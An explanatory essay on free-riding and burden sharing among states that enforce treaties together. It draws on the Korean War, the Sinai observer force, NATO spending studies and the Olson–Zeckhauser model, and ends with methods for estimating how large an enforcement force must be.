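# Free-riding and unequal contributions when states enforce treaties together

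## What it means for states to enforce a treaty together

No world government enforces treaties, so when a state breaks one, the other members have to respond themselves by imposing sanctions, paying inspectors, or sending ships and soldiers. Each member benefits when the treaty holds, even if it did nothing to help, which gives each some reason to leave the work to the others. Burden sharing is the division of money, people, equipment and risk among the states in a joint undertaking. Economists have studied it in military alliances since the 1960s.

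The Korean War shows how lopsided the division can become. The Charter of the United Nations (1945), itself a treaty, commits members not to use force against other states and requires the organisation to ensure that non-members do the same so far as peace requires. North Korea, a non-member, invaded the South in June 1950, and the Security Council, the UN organ responsible for peace and security, asked members to help repel the attack. Anzac Portal's *United Nations Forces in the Korean War* counts sixteen states that sent fighting units and five that sent hospitals or field ambulances. When the fighting stopped in July 1953, the United States had 302,483 personnel on the ground, South Korea 590,911, and all the other contributors together 39,145, according to the US Army figures in Korean War Online's *The Foundation of Freedom is the Courage of Ordinary People*. Excluding South Korea,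 which was fighting for its own territory, the United States supplied 89 per cent of the force, and it had supplied 90 per cent two years earlier, while Luxembourg sent 44 men.

Judging whether the other contributors were taking advantage of the United States is harder than these figures suggest, because the answer depends on how some terms are defined.

### Terms

Enforcement is action that stops, punishes or deters a breach of a treaty. Lawyers sometimes use the word more broadly. Dunworth's *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties* (2019) describes a scale that starts with technical and legal help for states that are trying to comply and ends with sanctions. *Compliance and Enforcement* (Hoffberger-Pippan, Jakob and Klymova, 2025) is closer to the narrow sense, since it treats enforcement as a deterrent against violations or a reaction to them. The narrow sense is more useful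 for studying who contributes, because stopping a violator benefits all the members, whereas help with drafting a law goes to one state.

Verification means finding out whether a state is keeping a treaty. International inspectors can do this on site, and states can do it themselves with satellites, radar and other intelligence, which arms-control lawyers call national technical means. Enforcement depends on the facts that verification provides, but a government may readily pay for inspectors and still refuse to act on what they find.

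A public good benefits everyone, including those who did not contribute to it, and one person's benefit does not reduce another's. Enforcing a treaty is often a public good. If defeating one invader deters others, states that sent no troops are safer too, and their safety does not reduce anyone else's. A public good can be worth more to some states than to others. In the Korean War, South Korea's survival was at stake, while Colombia, which sent about a thousand soldiers, faced no such threat. States may also receive private benefits, which are gains they get for themselves by contributing, such as payment, training or influence.

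A state free-rides when it enjoys a shared benefit but contributes less than it would if it could not rely on others to contribute. This definition compares a state's contribution with what that same state would otherwise have given, not with what its neighbours give.

### Four ways of organising enforcement

The simplest arrangement is for each state to act separately, using its own forces or economic measures. International law allows countermeasures, which are actions by one or more states in response to another's violation. Dunworth gives the example of a dispute over an air services agreement, in which the United States acted against French flights after what it considered a French breach. In 1978 a tribunal found that the United States had not acted wrongly. The government that acts makes the decision, bears the cost and faces any retaliation. It must also persuade others that a breach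 occurred. Dunworth expects countermeasures to be politically difficult without credible, independent confirmation, and she doubts whether the law permits them at all against breaches of some weapons bans. Armed force is more restricted still, since the Charter allows it only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval.

States can also place national contingents under one command. A contingent is the personnel one state sends to a joint force, usually under its own officers. For Korea, the UN Security Council (1950) recommended a unified command under the United States in its resolution 84 and asked the US government to name the commander. Under this arrangement, each government decides whether to send troops and how many, and the commander decides how to use them. The contingents do not always face danger in proportion to their size. *United Nations Command*, an archived history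 page, lists 33,629 American, 1,109 British and 717 Turkish dead. Relative to each contingent's strength at the armistice, that is about 11 deaths for every hundred American personnel, 8 for every hundred British and 13 for every hundred Turkish. These are not death rates, because troops rotated through Korea, but they suggest that a modest contingent can bear a heavy share of the risk.

The money for such a force may come from states that send no soldiers to it. The Multinational Force and Observers, or MFO, has supervised the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel in the Sinai since the early 1980s. It observes, verifies and reports, so it is more a verification force than an enforcement force, though it is organised in the same way. According to the MFO's *Financial Information*, Egypt, Israel and the United States each pay a third of its annual budget after donations. Fourteen states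 supply the troops, including the United States but not Egypt or Israel. The American contingent is 465 by the MFO's figures, in a force that numbered 1,164 in 2025.

A permanent body can employ its own inspectors, as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does for the chemical weapons ban and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear materials. Member states fund a common budget, so nobody has to find a volunteer government for each inspection. The organisation's staff bear the physical risk, but they do not decide what happens to a violator. At the OPCW, a Technical Secretariat investigates, and the 41 states on the Executive Council and the conference of all members judge the findings and choose a response. Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues stress that determining a breach and deciding on enforcement remain political acts of states. A permanent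 inspectorate therefore does a good deal to secure contributions to verification but rather little to secure contributions to enforcement.

Finally, a treaty may permit any willing state to act, and piracy is the standard case. Shearer's *Piracy* (2017) describes it as the first crime to come under universal jurisdiction, the power of any state to deal with an offender regardless of nationality. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, every state may seize a pirate ship on the high seas and arrest the people aboard, though a country normally handles armed robbery in its own territorial waters, as the United Nations' *Legal Framework for the Repression of Piracy Under UNCLOS* explains. The state that sends a warship decides to act, pays for the voyage and takes the risk, while shipowners from every country benefit from the safer route. Applying this model to arms control would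 be much riskier. Pirates are private criminals, so arresting them seldom angers another government, but boarding a ship that works for a treaty-breaking state might start a war.

### What states can contribute

States can give money, personnel and equipment, or political support, and a state that gives generously in one form may give little in another. UN peacekeeping has long shown this split between money and people. Every member must help finance it, but each state chooses whether to send troops. Writing for the Stimson Center in Washington before a 2015 summit on peacekeeping, Yun observed that the five permanent members of the Security Council then paid most of the bill, with the United States alone paying about 30 per cent. Less developed countries, mostly in Africa and South Asia, had strong reasons to send soldiers, he wrote, including field experience, a better national image and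 revenue. These are private benefits in the sense above, which makes it harder to claim that the troop-sending states were bearing a burden for the rest.

Political support is less visible in a budget, but enforcement can fail without it. It includes voting for action, publicly confirming that a breach has occurred, letting forces cross one's territory, and refusing to trade with the violator. Some of this is expensive, and a country can suffer heavily from a joint measure without sending soldiers or paying into a fund. The Charter recognizes this by giving a state the right to consult the Security Council if sanctions against another state cause it special economic problems.

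Counting only one kind of contribution can therefore make a state's share look too large or too small. For example, *COVAX and the many meanings of sharing* criticizes a proposed formula for financing COVAX, a scheme to supply vaccines across the world. The formula used economic indicators such as national income. The paper objects that, by this measure, Germany might be paying its fair share even though it had bought up available doses and declined to share them early on.

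### Duty and permission

A state has a duty to contribute if withholding would break an obligation, whereas a state that is only permitted to contribute may lawfully decline. The UN Charter contains both arrangements. Members must pay the organisation's expenses as apportioned by the General Assembly, through assessed contributions, which are payments owed under an agreed formula. They must also carry out the Security Council's decisions, including those on economic sanctions. Article 43 commits members to make armed forces available, but only "in accordance with a special agreement or agreements", which each signatory must then ratify. No state has ever concluded such an agreement, so the Council has had to rely on states that volunteer forces.

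Under Article 39, the Council may either recommend or decide, so a resolution's wording determines whether states must comply. Resolution 84 recommended that members already providing forces for Korea place them under the American command. It did not require any state to provide forces, so a state that sent none broke no rule, and Luxembourg did more than it was legally obliged to do when it sent 44 men.

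A treaty can bind states to help enforce it without setting how much each must do. The United Nations' *Piracy Under International Law* quotes Article 100 of the Law of the Sea Convention, which requires all states to cooperate "to the fullest possible extent" in repressing piracy but does not specify a number of ships. The convention also permits states to seize pirate ships but does not require them to. A government with a large navy and no patrols could be in breach of the duty to cooperate, but it would be hard to say by how much.

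The Sinai force relies on both binding obligations and voluntary commitments. The 1981 protocol requires Egypt and Israel to split equally any expenses that other sources do not cover. The United States has formally pledged a third of the budget, subject to authorisation and funding by Congress. The US General Accounting Office (GAO) reported in 1995 that each country sending troops had its own participation agreement, so a government was obliged to provide soldiers only once it had accepted that obligation.

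An authorized force can still fall well short of its plan. The policing operation in Haiti is a recent example. It does not enforce a treaty, but it depends on voluntary contributions from member states, according to Reuters' *Chad to gradually replace Kenyan force in Haiti through October* (2026). The first mission stayed at about 1,000 personnel, though 2,500 were planned. By April 2026, states had pledged more than $200 million for its successor and delivered $59 million, according to AP's *Haiti’s new UN-backed gang-fighting force exceeds funding expectations* (2026).

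A state can free-ride without breaking any legal obligation. Even a state that pays its assessment in full can be free-riding, if the formula sets that assessment below what the state would have spent on its own.

### Why unequal shares do not prove free-riding

Free-riding tends to produce unequal shares. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, argued that larger members of an alliance will pay more than their proportional share, even when every member follows only its own interest. As Zeckhauser later recalled it, their central finding was that the United States was getting the amount of help it should expect. But unequal shares alone don't show that states are free-riding. States also give different amounts because they differ in wealth and in how much they care about the outcome, and because some contribute in kind or collect private benefits. *Lumpy Goods and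 Cheap Riders* (2008) points to evidence against Olson and Zeckhauser's argument and finds the meaning of their claim about America's allies still very much in doubt.

By the definition above, Luxembourg was probably not free-riding in Korea, even though the United States sent more than ten times as many people per head of population. Luxembourg had roughly 300,000 inhabitants and the United States about 160 million. Luxembourg's 44 soldiers could accomplish nothing in Korea by themselves, and it would most likely have sent nobody if it had been unable to count on a large American army. States that contribute equally can also both be free-riding. In an invented example, two similar states each spend 20 million dollars on a joint patrol, but each would have spent 30 million if it had doubted that the other would contribute.

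The definition's weakness is that nobody can observe what a state would have done. The nearest substitute is to check whether a state gives less when its partners give more, but something else may have changed in the meantime.

### Four standards of a fair share

A state can avoid free-riding and still contribute less than its fair share, so fairness needs a separate standard. Four standards are in common use, and they can produce very different shares. Suppose two states, A and B, agree to enforce a ban on a weapon at a joint cost of $100 million a year. A is rich and far from the likely violator, while B is poorer and borders it.

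| Standard | Invented facts | A pays | B pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts | Two states | $50m | $50m |
| Ability to pay | National incomes of $900bn and $100bn | $90m | $10m |
| Benefit received | Enforcement prevents yearly losses of $100m for A and $300m for B | $25m | $75m |
| Responsibility for the problem | A sold 70 and B sold 30 of the 100 machines that made the weapon possible | $70m | $30m |

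Equal amounts are easy to calculate and suit a small group of parties that regard one another as equals, as in the Sinai budget, but they don't account for differences in size. Equality can also apply to people instead of states, an approach that *How unnecessarily high abatement costs and unresolved distributional issues undermine nutrient reductions* describes for pollution in the Baltic. Under this approach, if A had four times B's population, the split would be 80 to 20.

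Under the ability-to-pay principle, states that can afford more contribute more. The principle alone does not account for who caused the problem, as *Sharing the effort of the European Green Deal among countries* notes of its use in climate policy. Responsibility rests on a different idea of justice, which *Perceptions and underpinnings of climate justice demands* calls corrective because it aims to put right a past wrong. That idea fits poorly where the sales were lawful and the seller did not know what the buyer intended. Also, the violator is the state most responsible for a breach and the least likely to pay.

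If states divide the cost in proportion to benefit, every state gains so long as the total benefit exceeds the cost. A pays $25 million to avoid losses of $100 million, and B pays $75 million to avoid losses of $300 million. Dividing by ability to pay does not guarantee this. If the cost rose to $120 million, A's 90 per cent share would be $108 million, more than the $100 million it would save, and A might well leave an arrangement that still benefits the two states as a whole. *Climate change control* makes this objection to moral formulas in general, since sovereign states have to consent to them. The drawback of dividing by benefit is that somebody must estimate the benefits, and each state has a reason to understate its own.

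Suppose that B pays $20 million. That is twice its share by ability but less than its share by the other three standards. These comparisons don't establish whether B is free-riding. It is free-riding if it would have spent $60 million had it been unable to rely on A, but not if it would have spent $15 million.

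## Predicting which states will contribute and which will hold back

Nobody can observe what a state would have spent without partners to rely on, but one can work out what would have been in its interest to spend. Olson and Zeckhauser took this approach to NATO, the military alliance of the United States, Canada and much of Europe. Its larger members spent a higher percentage of their income on defence than its smaller ones, even though the European members were much nearer the front line. Olson and Zeckhauser's model explains this without assuming, as some people do, that Americans are morally superior.

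### The 1966 model

A state with no allies buys defence up to the point where one more unit is worth no more to it than the other goods it would have to give up. When it joins an alliance, its partners' forces protect it for free, which has the same effect as a rise in its income. It will usually spend part of this gain on something other than defence, so its own military budget shrinks. The state's reaction function shows how much defence it will supply for each amount its allies supply.

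Each ally's spending depends on what the others spend, and it settles at a Nash equilibrium, where each state's contribution is its best response to everyone else's. If one ally wants far more defence than the others, it may supply all of it. Olson and Zeckhauser illustrate this with two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Once Big Atlantis has bought the amount it wants for itself, Little Atlantis already has more defence than it would have bought alone, so it buys nothing.

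That extreme result ignores income effects, meaning that a country's willingness to give up more depends on what it has already given up. With income effects, Little Atlantis may supply some defence, though still less than its proportional share. Suppose the countries are alike except that Big Atlantis has twice the population and income, and that it supplies twice as much defence. Each citizen then pays the same amount and gets the same protection. But one more unit of defence would benefit twice as many people in Big Atlantis, so it is worth twice as much to that country, while it costs both countries the same. They cannot both be satisfied with their current spending, so Big Atlantis will add to its forces or Little Atlantis will cut its own, and Little Atlantis will end up supplying less than a third of the total.

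Size in this model means the absolute value a state places on the shared good. A high national income raises that value, but so can a hostile ideology or a border with the enemy. If two allies had equal incomes but one worried more about the common enemy, the more worried one would bear a larger share of the costs than of the benefits. A poor state bordering a likely treaty violator can therefore count as "large" in predictions of who will contribute.

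The model also predicts that the total will be too small. Each state ignores its partners' gains and stops buying when its own gain from one more unit has fallen to the cost of that unit. The group would do best to continue until the members' combined gain from one more unit had fallen to that cost.

### A worked example

In this invented example, three states can buy units of enforcement at a cost of 1 each, and G is the total they buy. State i gains b·ln(G), where b measures how much it values enforcement and ln is the natural logarithm, so each additional unit is worth less than the one before. One more unit is worth about b/G to the state. A state acting alone keeps buying until b/G falls to 1, the cost of a unit, so it buys b units. With b equal to 60, 30 and 10, the three states would buy 60, 30 and 10 units if each acted alone.

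Together the states buy only 60 units, all paid for by the largest. Another unit would then be worth 0.5 to the middle state and about 0.17 to the smallest, so neither will pay 1 for it. For the group as a whole, another unit is worth 100/G, which stays above the cost of 1 until the total, G, reaches 100.

| | Largest | Middle | Smallest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value placed on enforcement (b) | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
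| Units bought if acting alone | 60 | 30 | 10 | – |
| Units bought when all share the benefit | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| The same, with private benefits for the two smaller states | 44 | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| Best total for the group | – | – | – | 100 |

The missing 40 units would bring gains of about 51, of which 31 would go to the largest state, 15 to the middle one and 5 to the smallest. If the states split the cost of these 40 units in proportion to the gains, they would pay 24, 12 and 4, and each would gain more than it paid. But if they split the cost of all 100 units in the same proportions, the middle state would pay 30, where it now pays nothing, for extra enforcement worth 15 to it, and the smallest would pay 10 for a gain of 5. Both have good reason to reject a formula that charges them exactly according to benefit, because they are comparing it with an arrangement in which somebody else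 pays.

The largest state might threaten to stop contributing unless its partners contribute more. Olson and Zeckhauser left this kind of bargaining out of their model, partly because they doubted that such threats work. The largest state would lose the most if the shared effort collapsed, so its partners may not believe the threat. It also has less to gain from bargaining hard than a small partner does, because the small partner can add only a little to the total, while the largest state can add a lot.

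### Private benefits

Olson and Zeckhauser point out that Portugal raised forces for a purely national aim, suppressing the independence movement in Angola, and that these forces may also have strengthened NATO. Such private benefits lead small states to contribute more than the basic model predicts.

Suppose that each of the two smaller states in the example also gains 5·ln(g) from its own contribution g, perhaps because its soldiers receive training. One more unit is now worth 30/G + 5/g to the middle state, where G is the total contribution. With G at 60, this equals 1 when g is 10, so the middle state supplies 10 units. The same calculation for the smallest state gives 6. The largest state still wants a total of 60, and its partners now supply 16, so it cuts its own contribution to 44.

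There are now three contributors instead of one, but no more enforcement than before. The largest state regards its partners' units as perfect replacements for its own, so it supplies one fewer for each unit they add. A government may therefore be wrong to conclude that a joint force is stronger because more states have joined it. The new contributors have taken over about a quarter of the enforcement, but free-riding continues. They supply 16 units between them, although the middle state would supply 35 if it had to act alone and the smallest would supply 15. The largest state now free-rides too, supplying 44 units instead of the 60 it would supply alone.

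Olson and Zeckhauser were more hopeful, arguing that private benefits make the total larger as well as the shares more even. They drew the paradoxical conclusion that some mistrust among allies can be useful, since countries that fear one another keep bigger armies. Whether the total rises depends on what the largest contributor does. If it received the same private benefit as the others, the total in the example would rise to about 66. The total would also rise if the two smaller states' private benefits were nearly four times as strong, because those states would then supply more than 60 units on their own. The example also leaves out income effects. A large state that saves money when others join might spend some of the savings on more enforcement, and the total would then grow, though by less than the newcomers supply.

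### How individual efforts combine

So far, a unit of effort has counted the same whichever state contributes it, and the total has been the sum of all contributions. This is roughly how patrols over a large area of sea work. In other tasks, efforts combine differently, which changes the prediction about which states will hold back.

Controls on exporting a dangerous component are only as good as the weakest member's, because a smuggler will use the country with the laxest customs service. Suppose that the gain to each state is still b·ln(G), but G is now the lowest effort that any of the three makes. The smallest state will supply at most 10 units, and the other two have no reason to exceed its level, since the extra effort would be wasted. All three could also settle at a lower common level if each expects the others to do little. The group would do best if each supplied about 33 units.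 No state can free-ride, because a state that slackens immediately reduces its own protection. But the state with the least interest in the treaty sets the standard for everyone, so the larger states would gain by paying for its customs officers.

Sometimes one strong effort is enough. If a single satellite photograph proves that a country has built a banned factory, nine more add little. In the example, G then becomes the highest individual effort. The largest state may supply 60 while the others do nothing, as before. In another stable outcome, the middle state supplies 30 and the largest does nothing. To improve on the 30, the largest state would have to make a complete effort of its own, costing 60, and the improvement is worth only about 42 to it. Each would rather the other did the work, so both are likely to delay. Predictions based on size alone are less reliable in such cases, and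 it helps to know which government has already started.

A blockade may achieve nothing until there are enough ships to close every route. Suppose it needs 80 units of contributions, and success is worth 60, 30 and 10 units to the three states involved. No state would contribute 80 alone, so if each expects the others to contribute nothing, none will contribute. If they expect one another to contribute, they can divide the 80 units in many ways, such as 48, 24 and 8. Any state that then pulled out would make the whole blockade fail and lose its own benefit, so each has a strong reason to stay. But if 50 units are enough, the state that gains 60 would supply them all if it had to, and the others, knowing this, can wait for it to act.

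Olson and Zeckhauser considered thresholds in a footnote. They wrote that a small country on its own might spend nothing on defence because it could never defeat any likely enemy, but might spend more in an alliance, where its forces could make the difference between defeat and victory. They thought this unlikely in practice, since even a small army can threaten an attacker with enough losses to deter it.

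### Tests on alliance spending

Olson and Zeckhauser tested their model on fourteen NATO members in 1964. They ranked the countries by national product and by the percentage of it spent on defence. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.49, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical order. The United States spent 9.0 per cent and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. Portugal, the second-smallest economy of the fourteen, spent the second-highest percentage, 7.7, which fits what they said about Angola. Among 97 members of the United Nations in 1961, the larger economies also did better at paying their assigned quotas, with a correlation of 0.40.

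Their most interesting test examined NATO's shared depots and pipelines, which the model predicts will be an exception. Each member paid an agreed percentage of every addition to these facilities, unlike the arrangement for its armies. A state that pays only part of the cost of each unit has less reason to stop early, so the burden should not fall so heavily on the large members. It fell more heavily on the small ones, and the correlation between national income and the share of income spent on these facilities was −0.54. This supports the model but is not decisive, because all the facilities were in continental Europe and eventually became the property of the countries where they stood, so the smaller members were also buying something for themselves.

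Later figures gave less support to the main result. Plümper and Neumayer (2015), in *Free-riding in alliances*, report that Sandler and Forbes calculated a correlation of only 0.32 for 1960, falling to 0.10 by 1975. Olson and Zeckhauser had obtained 0.64 for 1960 from different data, so the choice of data evidently matters a good deal. Sandler and Forbes attributed the decline to a change in NATO's strategy. A nuclear threat that deters an attack on one ally deters attacks on all of them, but from 1967 NATO relied more on the ability to fight at lower levels of violence, and weapons bought for that purpose mainly protect the country that has them. On this view, allies could then leave less of their defence to others. Plümper and Neumayer are sceptical. They argue that weapons that protect the United States also let it defend an ally at lower risk to itself, which may make its promises to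 small allies more credible.

They also have a more basic objection to all these comparisons. The United States had military interests all over the world and Denmark did not. The United States would probably have spent a larger share of its income than Denmark even if NATO had never existed, so the difference cannot show that Denmark was free-riding.

Plümper and Neumayer compared year-to-year changes in military spending by twelve of the smaller allies from 1956 to 1988, using 395 observations. They estimated how strongly each country's spending responded to growth in American spending, and to growth in Soviet spending in the years when Soviet spending grew faster. They added the two responses together and called a country a free-rider if the sum was below 1. To avoid that label, an ally roughly had to keep pace with one superpower or the other. They controlled for economic growth, involvement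 in armed conflicts and the country's initial level of spending.

Eleven of the twelve countries fell below 1, with Portugal the exception at 1.1. Norway's responses added up to about 0.5 and Denmark's to 0.4, while Britain, among the largest of the group, had the lowest figure, about −0.4. West Germany's figure was 0.6, but it rose above 1 in one of the checks, so the paper treats its case as inconclusive. There was no sign that smaller countries free-rode more. The correlation between the degree of free-riding and the size of the economy was 0.10, and there was a 76 per cent probability of a correlation at least that far from zero arising by chance. Location mattered more. With Portugal excluded, countries that bordered the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, or lay within 150 miles of it by sea free-rode less, with a correlation of −0.72.

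The correlation of 0.10 counts against the simple version of the 1966 model, in which income predicts who holds back. But with only twelve countries, that result is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6. The finding about location fits the model more easily, since a country close to the enemy has more to lose and should value defence more, but it also rests on a handful of countries.

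Plümper and Neumayer's score is also an imperfect measure of free-riding. A government that failed to keep pace with the superpowers would score below 1 whether it was relying on Washington or didn't think the latest Soviet increase endangered it. The method can also err in the other direction, as Plümper and Neumayer acknowledge, because a country that starts with a tiny army and expands it at the American rate would pass the test.

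Country size predicts contributions better in a study outside defence. Frech, Pauly and colleagues (2026), in *Pharmaceutical Pricing and R&D as a Global Public Good*, treat the profit that drug companies earn in each country as that country's contribution to research on new medicines, which benefits patients everywhere. Using 2018 prices, they find that larger countries contribute disproportionately more. Other countries paid on average 43 per cent of American prices for branded drugs, so they contributed less than the United States, but the extreme version of the model predicts that they would contribute nothing to research. They may contribute because a country that refuses to pay may have to wait for new medicines, a penalty that seldom applies to a state that stays out of a blockade. Institutions may also partly explain the higher American prices, since most other governments set or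 negotiate drug prices and the US federal government traditionally has not.

### When lower spending reflects efficiency

A state may also spend less because cooperation has made defence cheaper. Since the early 1990s, governments have signed many bilateral defence cooperation agreements, covering areas such as training, joint exercises, the arms trade and shared intelligence. Unlike alliance treaties, these agreements contain no promise to fight. If free-riding grew with the number of partners, states with more agreements should spend less on defence.

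Statistical work on these agreements finds the opposite, at least when one counts each agreement separately. The method simulates how states choose partners and set budgets over time, then finds the estimates that best reproduce the actual record. One more agreement raises by about 9 per cent the odds that a state will move up a step on an eleven-step scale of military spending. A plausible reason is that two partners can watch each other closely, and either can withhold cooperation if the other does too little.

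A state is less likely to increase its spending, however, when its partners also have agreements with one another. Each pair of partners linked in this way lowers the odds of an increase by about 2 per cent, and twenty pairs lower them by 35 per cent. The estimates suggest that the reason is efficiency rather than free-riding. Countries that use the same ammunition, refuelling equipment and rules for handling secrets can adapt their forces once and work with several partners. Free-riding is also easier in a close group, because it is harder to punish one member without hurting the rest. But if that were the cause, the effect should be greater where the partners spend heavily and there is more to take advantage of, and the estimates show no such pattern.

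The inference is indirect, since it rests on failing to find an effect and nobody measured how much security the money bought. Still, it gives a treaty organisation a reason to check what its members are getting before it complains about a falling budget. If five states replace their separate satellite programmes with one shared programme, they will spend less on verification but may know just as much as before.

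### Would a government trust its allies that far?

In *Do Allies Really Free Ride?*, Lanoszka (2015) doubts that free-riding is as common or as harmful as American politicians claim, mainly because free-riding requires a great deal of trust. A weak state that neglects its army has the most to lose if its protector makes a deal with the enemy or fails to defend it. Poles remember that Britain and France declared war on Germany for Poland's sake in 1939 but did little to help.

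Lanoszka finds signs of this mistrust during the Cold War. In the late 1950s West Germany, France and Italy, each with its own doubts about American guarantees, began a joint project to build nuclear weapons. Charles de Gaulle cancelled it after returning to power, and France later built its own. The other allies gave up the idea under American pressure. He describes this as a grand bargain in which they accepted protection and did without the one weapon that could have made them self-reliant. West Germany's modest army also suited neighbours who did not want the country fully rearmed. Counting these states as free-riders would blame them for an arrangement their partners wanted.

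Low spending may also mean that a government sees little danger. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western Europe had no obvious enemy to arm against. When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, several of the countries that felt most exposed strengthened their defences. Lithuania brought back conscription in February 2015 and planned to double its defence budget, and Poland, which had already doubled its spending since 2002, pressed on with buying helicopters and missile defences. Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic were less worried about Russia and did less. Lanoszka concludes that states provide for their own security and don't depend on others as a first resort.

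Plümper and Neumayer answer the argument about trust by saying that uncertainty about a protector reduces the temptation to free-ride but doesn't remove it. The protector cannot credibly threaten to abandon an ally whose survival it needs. The United States, for example, could hardly have let the Soviet Union take Denmark to punish the Danes for spending too little on defence. The temptation therefore depends on how closely the allies' interests coincide.

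The events after 2014 are weaker evidence against free-riding than they first appear, because a country can respond to a threat and still do less than it would have done without allies. Lithuania's president said that the Baltic states had to be able to hold out by themselves for at least 72 hours, until NATO could help. This was a serious effort for a small country, but the plan still depended on NATO's help. Nobody knows what Lithuania would have done without that prospect. If it would have armed far more heavily, then it was free-riding. But it might instead have decided that resistance was hopeless and tried to come to terms with Moscow, in which case it was not free-riding.

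Lanoszka is more convincing when he says that a low budget proves very little by itself. He also argues that a few more Baltic battalions would hardly change the military balance with a nuclear-armed Russia. That could make free-riding less important, but it does not show that free-riding is absent.

### From alliances to treaties

Alliance spending is the best-studied case of states sharing the cost of a common good, but a state usually gains more for itself from military spending than from enforcing a treaty. An army mainly protects the country that pays for it and can be used for other purposes, while a patrol against smugglers on the other side of the world benefits that country much less. A state that keeps a respectable army while relying on its allies may therefore contribute nothing to a distant enforcement mission, so NATO figures probably understate the temptation to hold back from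 treaty enforcement.

Alliances can leave outsiders unprotected, whereas a ban on a weapon makes non-members safer too. An alliance also usually faces an enemy outside its ranks, but a treaty violator may be a fellow member, with customers and friends among the states that ought to act against it. A government may therefore stay out to avoid losing a trading partner, a loss that doesn't appear in any defence budget. Studies of military spending are least informative about tasks in which the weakest effort decides the result, such as export controls, because NATO's critics and defenders have mostly argued about total spending.

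The most useful lesson from the alliance studies is that a forecast should start with what each state stands to lose from a breach and treat national income as a limit on what it can pay. The invented states A and B share the enforcement of a weapons ban. A is richer, but B stands to lose three times as much from a breach. If B can find the money, it is more likely to pay first, and A is more likely to wait and see how much B pays. A forecast based on income would instead have A as the main contributor.

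## Estimating how large an enforcement force must be

The hypothetical states A and B took the $100 million annual cost of enforcing their weapons ban as given. In practice, planners have to estimate how many soldiers, ships or inspectors the job requires, and each state's share depends on that estimate. They can list the tasks and the units each one needs, apply a ratio of personnel to population or territory, or decide what chance of detection would deter a violator and calculate the force needed to achieve it.

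The methods can give very different numbers for the same job, and governments will favour the number that suits them. This happened in 1993, when the UN Security Council declared six places in Bosnia "safe areas" and had to decide how many soldiers to send. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to General Assembly resolution 53/35* (1999) records much of the argument in its account of how one of the six, Srebrenica, fell.

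### Listing the tasks

Suppose a blockade must keep two ships in each of four sea channels at all times. If the need for fuel, repairs and rest limits each ship to a third of its time on station, the blockade needs 24 ships. The numbers are invented, but military staffs reason this way. The main advantage of this method is that anyone can see where the total comes from. A government that thinks 24 is too many has to say which channel can go unwatched, or why the ships can stay out longer. Listing what the blockade needs also shows what kind of help is missing, since 24 warships cannot keep up a blockade without a tanker to refuel them.

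However, the total depends heavily on the assumptions. If each ship can spend half its time on station, 16 are enough. A vague task makes the estimate even less reliable. The United Nations' Srebrenica report describes several versions of a force for the safe areas that France proposed in May 1993. The larger of two "light" versions had a brigade of 5,000 in Sarajevo and four battalions of 900 for the other places, or 8,600 in all. The "heavy" version had a division in Sarajevo and a brigade in each of the others. If a division is two brigades, that makes about 35,000 for the six safe areas. Both versions covered almost the same places, but the light force was meant only to deter attacks, while the heavy one was large enough to fight.

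Lists also tend to leave out work that nobody foresaw. In the *Report of the Secretary-General Pursuant to Resolution 844 (1993)* (1994), UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali wrote that guarding collected weapons was tying down scarce troops who could have been patrolling. He added that moving soldiers out of a safe area once it was calm had proved difficult, even when another place needed them more urgently.

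### Applying a ratio

Estimating the force from a ratio of soldiers to inhabitants is quicker than working from a task list. At a hypothetical ratio of 5 soldiers per thousand inhabitants, a province of two million people needs 10,000 soldiers. The planner doesn't need detailed knowledge of the terrain or the enemy and can easily compare the result with earlier missions. The ratio also helps check a task list. If the list for the same province gives a total of 600 soldiers, it probably leaves out some tasks.

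A ratio taken from earlier missions reflects what governments were willing to send as well as what the work required. If past forces were too small, forces sized by the ratio will be too small as well. Using the ratio also assumes that danger rises with the number of inhabitants. When members of the Security Council visited Srebrenica in April 1993, they feared a massacre of 25,000 people. At 5 soldiers per thousand people, the town would have needed 125. It already had about 170 UN troops, mostly Canadian, and the Serb army around it was completely dominant. The number of soldiers needed to stop that army had little to do with the town's population.

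Ratios of troops to territory fail in a similar way. In 1994 the Bosnian Serbs agreed to withdraw all their forces from within 3 kilometres of the centre of Gorazde, another safe area, and their heavy weapons from within 20 kilometres. The larger circle has about 44 times the area of the smaller one, but watching it doesn't necessarily take 44 times as many people, because a tank is easier to find than a man with a rifle.

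Force-to-population ratios work best where the task is spread evenly over a population, as in policing a city or collecting illegal guns. They are least useful for most arms-control treaties. A country with two uranium enrichment plants needs the same number of inspectors whether it has 5 million people or 50 million.

### Working back from the chance of detection

The third method starts with the violator's incentives. Suppose a secret breach is worth 100 to a government if it gets away with it. If it is caught, it loses this gain and suffers a penalty worth 100. When the chance of being caught is q, the breach is worth 100(1 − q) − 100q on average, which is zero when q is 0.5 and negative when q is higher. If the breach is worth 400 and the penalty is still 100, q has to exceed 0.8 for the average to be negative.

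Now suppose that each patrol has a 0.1 chance of catching the violation, independently of the others. Each patrol misses it with probability 0.9, and n patrols all miss it with probability 0.9ⁿ, so the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. Seven patrols raise this chance to 0.52, which deters the government with the smaller gain. Deterring the government with the larger gain takes sixteen patrols, which raise the chance to 0.81. The first patrol adds 10 percentage points to the chance of detection, but the sixteenth adds only about 2.

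Four patrols give a 0.34 chance of detection and deter neither government. A coalition that sends four has paid for more than half of the smaller adequate force, but the violator still expects to profit. Although each patrol makes detection more likely, deterrence therefore has a threshold, like the blockade that achieves nothing until enough ships have arrived.

The method is useful because it ties the size of the force to its purpose. It can also be used to find alternatives to a larger force. If the penalty for the breach worth 400 rose from 100 to 400, seven patrols would be enough instead of sixteen. But this would shift the burden from the states that patrol to those that impose the penalty, for example by giving up trade with the violator.

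Detection also deters nobody unless governments act on it. If governments punish only half of the breaches that patrols discover, the chance of punishment cannot exceed 0.5, and no number of patrols will deter even the government with the smaller gain. The states would then do better to agree in advance on how they will respond than to spend money on more patrols.

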